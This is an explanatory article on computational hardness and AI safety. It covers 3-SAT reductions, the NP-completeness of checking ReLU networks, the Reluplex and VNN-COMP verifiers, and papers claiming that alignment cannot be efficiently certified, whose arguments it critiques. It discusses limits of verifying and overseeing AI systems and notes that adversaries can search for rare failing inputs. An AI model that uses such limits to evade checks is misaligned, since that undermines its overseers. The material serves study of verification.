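# Computational intractability and NP-hardness as limits on aligning and verifying AI

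## What computational hardness means and how it entered debates on AI safety

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory algorithms need to solve a problem. Its best-known results concern problems that a computer could solve by trying every possibility, but that no known method solves quickly on all inputs. Computer scientists call many of these problems NP-hard. They arise in scheduling and route planning, and in some questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether a neural network ever produces a forbidden output, or whether a system is aligned, meaning that it acts as the people responsible for it intend.

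Some writers on AI safety argue that hardness theorems show nobody can verify an advanced AI system or certify it as aligned. A related argument is that no method can learn human-level ability from data in any feasible time. Much of the mathematics is well established, but people dispute how far a theorem about the hardest possible inputs applies to the systems that engineers build.

### Problems, certificates and reductions

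Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions, and they measure running time against the size of the input. Their standard example is 3-SAT. An input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions on variables, each of which can be true or false. Every condition has three parts joined by "or", and each part is a variable or its negation. The question is whether one choice of values makes all the conditions true at once. For example:

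- x or y or z
- not x or not y or z
- x or not y or not z

Making x true and y false satisfies all three, whatever z is. Three variables allow only eight choices, so anyone can try them all. With n variables there are $2^n$ choices, and that number soon gets out of hand:

| n | $n^3$ | $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 27,000 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 1 million | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
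| 300 | 27 million | about $2 \times 10^{90}$ |

At a billion steps a second, a computer finishes $300^3$, or 27 million, steps in about a thirtieth of a second, but needs more than $10^{73}$ years for $2^{300}$ steps. Better hardware barely helps with the longer calculation, because adding a 301st variable doubles $2^n$ while raising $n^3$ by only one per cent.

Theorists therefore use polynomial time as their main dividing line between problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, where the exponent stays fixed. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. The line is rough, since an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is useless too, but it has worked well as a first guide.

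NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, the certificate is the satisfying choice of values, and the algorithm checks that each condition has a true part. Every problem in P is also in NP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such a certificate. An example is the question "does every choice of values break at least one condition?" A single choice that breaks none proves the answer is "no". Proving a "yes" seems to require either searching all $2^n$ choices or finding some clever argument, and nobody knows whether a short argument always exists. Safety questions tend to be of this second kind, because a "yes" means that something bad never happens. One bad case proves the system unsafe, but there may be no equally short proof that it is safe.

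A reduction translates one problem into another so that solving the second also solves the first. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, imagines in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) a request to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that theorists call a clique. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. The translation from 3-SAT creates three users for each condition, one for each of its parts. Two users from different conditions are friends unless they contradict each other, as "x" and "not x" do. If the list has m conditions, a clique of m users must contain exactly one user from each condition, with no two in contradiction, so making all those parts true satisfies the whole list. Conversely, a choice that satisfies the list makes at least one part true in every condition, and taking one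 such part from each gives a clique of m. The translation is quick, so a fast method for cliques would give a fast method for 3-SAT, which makes the clique problem at least as hard as 3-SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete. Fortnow writes that the list has since grown to tens of thousands of problems, all reducible to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

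Hardness of this kind is weaker than impossibility. Trying all $2^n$ choices solves 3-SAT, but the problem is intractable if the usual assumption holds, because no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. For an undecidable problem, no algorithm gives the right answer on all inputs, however long it runs. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. A theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953 extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Unlike the intractability of 3-SAT, these results don't depend on an unproved assumption. Fortnow distinguishes the two kinds of problem in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), calling the halting problem "impossible to solve" and NP-complete problems "likely hard".

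### What a hardness theorem leaves open

An NP-hardness theorem is about the worst case. If P differs from NP, every algorithm that always answers 3-SAT correctly will be slow on some inputs. The theorem does not establish how common those inputs are. Average-case difficulty depends on the distribution of inputs. Simple methods find a solution to almost every random 3-SAT list with two conditions per variable, while the hard lists cluster at a little above four conditions per variable. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, and nobody has derived such hardness from P ≠ NP alone.

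When engineers ask whether a network behaves well on *every* input, they are asking about one network and one condition. The worst case in the complexity theorem ranges over all the networks and conditions that someone might submit for checking, so the theorem could be true even if every network that anyone has trained were easy to check.

Although 3-SAT and related problems are NP-hard, many instances can be solved in practice. Modern solvers guess some values, follow the consequences, and when they reach a contradiction, add a new condition that blocks the same mistake. Fortnow judges that people now rarely meet hard instances in ordinary work and have to look for them. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, and it is less reassuring where an adversary might search for hard instances. Small instances are also manageable, since exhaustive search over 30 variables tests about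 a billion combinations of values.

Restricting the problem can remove the difficulty. If each condition has two parts instead of three, it amounts to an implication ("if not x, then y"), and an algorithm only has to follow chains of implications and look for a contradiction, which takes polynomial time. Randomised algorithms can also help. Uwe Schöning's solves 3-SAT in roughly $(4/3)^n$ steps with a small chance of error. For 300 variables that is about $3 \times 10^{37}$ steps, far fewer than exhaustive search needs but still too many to be practical.

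Whether an approximate answer is easier to find than an exact one depends on the problem. If each condition mentions three different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. But Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for lists whose conditions can all be satisfied. Many results on the hardness of approximation had assumed the unique games conjecture. Theorists can now prove more limits of this type because OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

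### Whether P differs from NP

All of these conclusions depend on P differing from NP, which nobody has proved. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, dates the question to 1971, and Fortnow's post of 3 December 2026 still describes it as open. The reasons for believing that the classes differ are informal. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two, while acknowledging that neither is a proof: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability without success, and finding one would make every problem in NP easy.

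A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible polynomial-time algorithm fails, including those that do not resemble a search. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026), Fortnow gives the deliberately silly example of an algorithm that looks for cliques by comparing certain eigenvalues, which are numbers computed from the friendship network. The algorithm does not work, but a proof must rule it out along with infinitely many others. Fortnow expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and repeated that view in December after an autumn of remarkable AI-generated results.

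Others have become less sure about the timing. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent of an n×n matrix, a sum of products that differs from the determinant only in lacking minus signs. The determinant can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications, but Anthropic proved that the number needed for the permanent grows at least as fast as $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, which eventually exceeds every polynomial (Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The result covers only computations built from addition and multiplication, so P versus NP remains open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95%. The next day, he wrote of feeling "in my bones" that a proof was not far off (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl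 that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026).

Aaronson's figure had stood at 97% until October, when another assumption was disproved. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT requires at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c above zero, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Theorists used it, and a stronger version, to derive more precise lower bounds than P ≠ NP gives. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow conceded that nobody could be completely confident of the stronger version, but he thought a disproof unlikely in the near future. Ten years later OpenAI disproved both, and Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Any lower bound that depends on the hypothesis, in AI or elsewhere, now has a false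 premise. The premise behind NP-hardness results has not been disproved, since the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time.

The discovery also did not make any real instance easier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the paper's own parameters, that even the better of the algorithm's two versions goes beyond exhaustive search only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the solvers already in use. Theory and practice could differ in the same way whether or not P equals NP. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, or P might differ from NP while solvers handle every problem people care about.

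### Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey

Intractability takes its place beside older and better-known limits in a catalogue of impossibility claims about AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty theorems and conjectures from mathematics, economics, control theory and AI safety; the journal version is Brcic and Yampolskiy (2024), in *ACM Computing Surveys*. They sort the entries by mechanism:

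- **Deduction:** no formal system or algorithm reaches every truth of a certain kind. Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the halting problem and Rice's theorem belong here.
- **Indistinguishability:** different causes produce the same data. A person's behaviour, for instance, does not by itself separate preferences from mistakes in planning.
- **Induction:** a finite set of observations fits many models. The "no free lunch" theorems prove that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all problems.
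- **Tradeoffs:** several desirable properties cannot hold together, as in Arrow's theorem on voting.
- **Intractability:** a solution exists in principle, but finding it takes more resources than anyone has.

Brcic and Yampolskiy further divide intractability into three kinds. Asymptotic limits are those of complexity theory, a field they call too rich to expand on. Physics-based limits come from natural bounds on computation, and they judge the current ones mostly too loose or too specific to discuss. Human-centred limits concern what people can follow and understand, which they think nobody has researched or measured well.

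Five entries in the survey's table are labeled as intractability, and they are an odd mix. One is unsurveyability, the idea that some mathematical proofs are too long for a person to take in, which the survey marks as unproven. It also limits readers more than it limits checking. For example, the page for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts", but there is a formal version of the result in the proof checker Lean.

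The entry on efficient learnability refers to Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner in this framework sees random labelled examples and must, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of new cases, all in polynomial time. The framework is rigorous and the survey marks the entry as proven, but Valiant only defined efficient learnability and identified some classes of rules that meet the definition. Showing that a particular class is not efficiently learnable takes a further theorem, usually with a further assumption, and claims that human-level ability is hard to learn need a theorem of this kind.

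"Bottom-up ethics" means that a machine works out how to act from cases and consequences rather than from rules set in advance. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark its intractability as proven and attribute it in one sentence to the game-theoretic nature of ethics. A hardness result would need a precise problem and a reduction, and their survey states neither, so the claim is much less firmly established than its label suggests. The intuition is probably that there are too many possible courses of events to examine. If five people each choose among four actions in each of ten rounds, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$. But a huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard, as 3-SAT with two-part conditions shows.

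Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick proved their "no-flattening" theorems without assuming P ≠ NP. The theorems show that a shallow neural network sometimes needs vastly more nodes than a deep one to do the same job. Multiplying n numbers takes $2^n$ nodes in a single hidden layer, but roughly 4n in a deep network. For 20 numbers, that is about a million nodes compared with 80. The theorems are about the number of nodes, not computing time, and they explain why depth is useful. Since modern networks are deep, it is hard to read the theorems as a limit on AI.

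The last entry, from a 2021 research report by Calude, Heidari and Sifakis, concerns functions of true-or-false inputs. According to the survey, parity, which asks whether an odd number of inputs are true, is exponentially hard for networks with one hidden layer to learn. The survey marks this as proven too, but its scope is narrow. A single layer of n simple threshold nodes can *compute* parity exactly. Node i switches on when at least i inputs are true, and the output alternately adds and subtracts the nodes. The exponential difficulty must therefore come from how the network learns or what its nodes can do. The result is also again restricted to a single hidden layer, and current systems are not.

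None of the five is about checking or aligning an existing system. The table has no entry for neural network verification, although a proof that it is NP-complete was in print by 2017. It lists "unverifiability" under deduction, as a corollary of Rice's theorem. The survey's conclusion that nobody can obtain a proof of 100% safety also comes from the deduction category. Brcic and Yampolskiy base it on the limits of deductive systems and the fact that AI operates in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. They add that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable".

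The first ground does not support so strong a conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides a given property for all programs. People can still prove things about one particular program, or build programs in a form that makes such proofs possible. The second ground is stronger, because any proof about a machine in the world is only as good as its description of the world, but that is a problem of modelling rather than computation. Neither ground draws on complexity theory, so removing all five intractability entries from the table would not weaken the case against perfect guarantees.

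## Why checking a neural network is NP-complete, and what verifiers achieve

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) contains the NP-completeness proof that Brcic and Yampolskiy's table leaves out. The proof concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs.

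Engineers use this question to look for violations. The input conditions describe a situation, such as another aircraft close by and approaching from the left. The output conditions describe an output the network should never produce in that situation. A "yes" means the network can produce that output, and a "no" means it never does on any of the infinitely many inputs that fit the situation.

### Turning 3-SAT into a network

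Katz and colleagues' reduction turns any 3-SAT list into a network. Take a list with two conditions:

- x1 or x2 or x3
- not x1 or not x2 or x3

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable enters as 1 − x. For each condition the network adds up the three parts to get a sum s, then computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - s).$$

If none of the three parts is true, s and y are both 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The last node adds the two y values, and the output condition requires a total of 2.

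| Input (x1, x2, x3) | s and y, first condition | s and y, second condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1½, 1 | 1½, 1 | 2 |

The first input passes and satisfies the list. The second fails because x1 and x2 are both true and x3 is false, which breaks the second condition. Each condition adds only a few nodes, so the translation is quick. Checking networks is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT.

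### Two errors and their repair

The third row of the table is a problem because network inputs are real numbers. Linear constraints can confine them to the range from 0 to 1 but cannot exclude the values in between. If every input is ½, every condition has s = 1½ and passes. This is true even for the list of all eight conditions that x1, x2 and x3 can form with and without "not", although no choice of true and false satisfies all eight.

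Katz and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty and attached an extra piece of network to each input. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for some very small ε, and the result has to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it admits every input from 0 to 1. At x = ½, for instance, both terms are zero, which the condition allows. Their replacement requires

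$$\max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\ x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 = 0.$$

The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so the equation holds only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget slightly differently in a longer version of their paper.

The other error was in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate, but a certificate has to be short, and they gave no limit on how many digits the real numbers in that input might need. Sälzer and Lange's certificate instead uses one bit per ReLU to record whether it is on or off. Once those states are fixed, every node is a linear function of the inputs, so checking the certificate only requires solving a linear program, which can be done in polynomial time.

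The theorem still holds despite both errors, and the new certificate shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns the ReLUs can have. A network with k ReLUs has at most $2^k$ patterns, and each requires one linear program, so checking takes polynomial time if k stays below a fixed limit.

### How simple a hard network can be

Few other restrictions make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For the two-condition list above, eight ReLUs are enough. The output is the sum of the three inputs' distances from ½, minus max(0, 1 − s) for each condition. It has to equal 1½, which is possible only if every input is 0 or 1 and no condition subtracts anything. The problem also stays NP-hard if the weights and constants can take only three values: zero, one positive and one negative.

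They left open whether limiting the number of inputs would help. It does if the number is very small. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. With five inputs, 300 boundaries divide the space into at most about 20 billion regions, and a computer can solve one linear program per region. With 3,072 inputs, as in a small colour image, there can be $2^{300}$ regions. For any fixed number of inputs d, this method takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d.

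That growth is probably unavoidable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces a version of the clique problem to deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network ever gives a positive output. In this version, the clique must contain one member from each of k groups. The number of network inputs, d, grows only in proportion to k, so a verification algorithm whose exponent did not depend on d would give a clique algorithm whose exponent did not depend on k. Theorists think such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist. The reduction does not rely on the refuted exponential time hypothesis.

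Fixing the number of inputs, d, does make some other questions easier, such as whether a network with a single hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. That problem is coNP-complete in general, but it has an algorithm whose exponent does not depend on d.

### Violations, proofs of safety, and transformers

Deciding whether a network is safe, meaning that *no* input breaks the rules, is coNP-complete. A violation has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If every safe network also had such a proof of its safety, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. Particular safe networks can still have short proofs. Violations can be hard to find, because finding one is NP-hard.

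For transformers, the type of network behind language models, even violations can lack short certificates. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a given transformer accepts any text at all, with no limit on the text's length, is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory exponential in the input size. Some of those problems are known to lie outside P, so the intractability of this one does not depend on P ≠ NP.

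The proof builds small transformers that accept a text only if it is a complete record of a computation on a memory of about $2^N$ cells. Such a computation can go through about $2^{2^N}$ memory states before it stops, and the shortest accepted text is then at least that long. For N = 8, that is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, so nobody could write the text down.

Two features of the theorem limit what it implies for deployed models. It assumes a simplified form of attention in which each position attends to exactly one other, although Bergsträßer and colleagues argue that the conclusions carry over to the limited numerical precision of real hardware. More importantly, it allows texts of unlimited length. A deployed model reads a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and within that limit a bad text is again a certificate that anyone can check by running the model. According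 to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few works address the verification of transformers, and nobody has yet explored general results on when the task is decidable.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues published the hardness proof together with Reluplex, an algorithm for the problem that often avoids the worst case. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear conditions. Simplex starts from values that may break some of the conditions and repairs them one at a time until all the conditions hold or no repair is possible. Reluplex treats the input and output of a ReLU as separate variables, allows their values to break the ReLU's rule temporarily, and repairs them in the same way. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a ReLU on and one with it off, only after repairing that ReLU five times.

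The algorithm also tracks the range of values each node can take. If a ReLU's input range is entirely negative, the ReLU is always off and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, the algorithm could often use these ranges to settle all the others.

Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take up less than three megabytes and replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

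The results on ten properties were mixed:

- **Property 1:** if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold (the lowest score is the best advice). Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days in total, and ran out of time on the other four.
- **Property 2:** in similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Here the written property was at fault.
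- **Property 7:** the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex ran out of time on the one network tested.
- **Property 8:** after "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the network advises either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a real counterexample, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

The deepest nesting of splits reported for Reluplex was 69, far below the 300 that a full case analysis could reach. On property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across all the networks, whereas a single network has up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight and never took longer than 93 seconds. However, Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its proofs were not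 fully guaranteed to be sound.

### Verifiers in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen tools on a common set of problems. The set still includes the ten aircraft properties, as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all 186, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found violations in 47. All three ran on graphics processors, so some of the improvement since 2017 comes from hardware.

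α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the competition. It passes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. If the bounds on the output rule out a violation, the proof is done. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem and tries again with tighter bounds. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the organisers penalised one of its answers as incorrect. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108 and no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

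One set of problems consists of random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks much as in the hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 problems, so even networks made by this kind of reduction need not be hard to verify at that size.

The difference between violations and safety also affects the competition's rules. A tool that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. They do not yet require a proof when a tool reports safety, though they would like to eventually.

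SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for violations and then tries to prove safety from bounds alone, without splitting. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. The gap in proofs is somewhat exaggerated because the designers of several problem sets had removed the cases that simple bounds could prove.

### Hardness and sheer size

Checking a language model runs into two separate obstacles. The first is worst-case hardness, which means that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The second is the model's size, which would be an obstacle even without exponential growth. Suppose a verification algorithm took only $n^3$ steps for a network with n parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters, so the algorithm would take $10^{36}$ steps. A computer that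 performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 30 billion years.

The two don't always go together, as α,β-CROWN's results in the competition show:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice given | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Reworded sentences keep their class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | Label survives changes to one, some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
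| CIFAR-100 classifiers (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, but left 77 problems unsolved on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer cases as safe. However, few if any of these cases contain violations, so they are a poor test for whether a tool wrongly calls networks safe, and ACT received penalties for ten answers elsewhere.

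How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is built. One program generates a set of problems by rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Even training aimed at provable robustness leaves hard cases. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way, on which α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. For one classifier, it failed on 14% of the questions.

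The tools also prove only narrow properties. Each image result covers small changes to one picture and doesn't extend to other pictures. In the sentence problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Even for the classifier alone, the property failed in 662 of the 1,080 cases.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a whole language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is old and small. It checks whether the predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. Fully calculating how all 50,257 possible outputs respond took too much computation. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 2 produced no wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model,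 but at one setting it certified only 40% of cases, compared with 54% for a factor of 1.5. Because the factor comes from experiments, a certified case could still contain a violation that the tests missed.

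## Arguments that alignment cannot be certified or computed efficiently

Hardness results for neural networks apply to alignment only once someone has defined what alignment requires. Arguments from complexity theory therefore start from an alignment property, a precise condition on a system's behaviour that stands in for "acts as intended". *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) covers any condition that some systems meet and others fail. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is about whether a system ever produces a harmful output. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) covers conditions that a designer could write in certain formal logics.

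All three argue that no verifier can simultaneously be sound (it never calls an unsafe system safe), complete (it always reaches the right verdict) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time).

| Source | Systems | Property | Result | Assumption that does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Feed-forward networks, which compute an output in one pass | Any non-trivial condition, over all inputs | NP-hard | The condition is a linear one over a whole region of inputs |
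| Agarwal | Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation | The same | Undecidable | Time and memory have no limit |
| Yao | Policies that can compute any logical formula | No harmful output on any input | coNP-complete | The tolerated error rate is below $2^{-m}$ for m input bits |
| Gumbau Mezquita | One fixed finite system | Conditions in partial fixed-point logic | PSPACE-hard | Alignment needs this logic |
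| Gumbau Mezquita | All finite systems at once | Conditions in first-order logic | Undecidable | Size has no limit |

### What the proofs establish

Agarwal's theorem combines Rice's theorem with a result by Katz and colleagues. The undecidability half holds for every non-trivial property of what a program computes, as Rice proved. The NP-hardness half covers fewer properties than its wording suggests. For example, "the output is positive when every input is zero" is a non-trivial property of a feed-forward network, but running the network once is enough to check it. Katz and colleagues' proof applies to linear conditions over a region of inputs. Many safety properties cover a large region, so the result still matters, but there is no equivalent of Rice's theorem for feed-forward networks.

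Systems that run one network repeatedly fall between the two cases. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks that take their own outputs as new inputs. Even with four nodes per layer, verification gets harder as the time limit grows, going from NP to NEXP, where certificates can be exponentially long. With no time limit, it is undecidable. Verifying a deployed system with a fixed limit on its steps is therefore decidable, but it may still take far too long.

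Agarwal adds a statistical argument about verifiers that only observe a system's answers. In an example where an adversary places a single threshold, a sound verifier that makes n queries has a miss rate of at least $1/(2(n+1))$, or one in 2,000 after 999 queries. This limit doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the network's weights, as α,β-CROWN does.

The first version of Agarwal's paper also argued that two networks can compute the same function and still differ in alignment. Much of its evidence came from systems that behave the same during training but differently in new situations. Such systems do not compute the same function, and the later version no longer includes this argument among its barriers.

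To illustrate the conflict, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square. A fast, sound method that passes bounds through the layers certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. A complete check of this network would be easy, because the 32 lines defined by the ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 regions, few enough to check one by one. The experiment therefore shows that one fast method is incomplete, not that a complete method has to be slow.

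Yao's reduction takes any formula with true-or-false variables and builds a policy, a rule from inputs to outputs, that acts safely exactly where the formula is true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every choice of values, and deciding whether it is true for every choice is coNP-complete. The proof is valid, but it largely restates the known result that proving a network safe is computationally hard.

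Yao then allows for a small error rate. If the formula is ever false, the policy fails on at least one of its $2^m$ inputs, so a tolerance below $2^{-m}$ leaves the problem just as hard. Yao concludes that the one-in-a-billion tolerance of high-stakes engineering is intractable for any sufficiently complex system, but the theorem stops covering that tolerance once the system has 30 input bits, because $2^{-30}$ is already slightly below one in a billion. With 29 bits or fewer, there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

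Random testing can handle the larger tolerance. About three billion random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, and the number of tests doesn't grow with m. At a thousand tests a second, this takes five weeks. The result assumes that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the tests, so it offers little protection against someone who searches for the rare input that fails.

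Another of Yao's theorems would make verification almost pointless. It states that safe networks have measure zero, meaning that a random choice of weights has zero probability of producing one. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, and calls a network safe if the margin reaches a threshold. The proof claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can push any safe network below the threshold, but this can be true only of a network exactly at the threshold. A network above it stays safe under every sufficiently small change, and those changes fill a positive volume. Yao's simulation is also hard to reconcile with the theorem, since 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

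### Finite systems and systems that change

Real computers are finite, and for a finite machine that always halts, someone could in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for one fixed system but argues that the check takes too long. The argument uses PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, and theorists expect its hardest problems to lie outside both.

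The link to alignment comes from a correspondence between logics and complexity classes. Over finite ordered structures, least fixed-point logic expresses exactly the conditions a computer can check in polynomial time. The richer partial fixed-point logic expresses exactly those a computer can check with polynomial memory. If alignment needs the richer logic, some alignment conditions are PSPACE-hard. The correspondence is a theorem, but Gumbau Mezquita simply asserts that alignment needs the richer logic.

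The weaker logic is enough to express some important safety conditions. One is "the system never reaches a forbidden state", a reachability condition that a computer can check in time polynomial in the number of states. But a machine with 300 bits of memory has $2^{300}$ states, and when complexity is measured against the machine's short description instead of the list of its states, the same problem is PSPACE-complete. This hardness comes from the size of the state space and would remain even if alignment were a very simple condition.

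Gumbau Mezquita also states that no sub-exponential procedure exists for the hardest conditions if P differs from PSPACE. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. This distinction matters because the 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 take sub-exponential time without settling whether P equals NP.

The undecidability result rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence is true in every finite structure. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many such structures. Capping their size leaves a finite number, which makes the question decidable.

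If the hardness results hold, soundness, completeness and tractability conflict almost by definition, because a sound and complete verifier solves the verification problem.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether the next modification will preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but this does not follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 10, and each modification adds 1 to its answer. A program that always answers 9 becomes unsafe at the next step, so this modification rule meets the theorem's conditions. But a program that starts by answering 11 goes on to answer 12, 13 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that it stays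 safe forever.

### Whether the right act is too hard to compute

A separate argument, about decisions rather than verification, is that perhaps no machine can work out the right act in time. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey only asserted such a limit, but *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) analyses specific problems from theories that judge acts by outcomes, rules or character.

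Stenseke introduces the subject with the example of choosing ingredients at a salad bar. The taste depends on the combination, so sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but revolting together. Finding the best salad is NP-hard. Thirty ingredients allow $2^{30} - 1$ salads, and imagining all of them at one per second would take 34 years. A moral choice can have the same form. For example, the ingredients could be aid projects that help or undermine one another, and the value of a combination could be the number of lives it saves.

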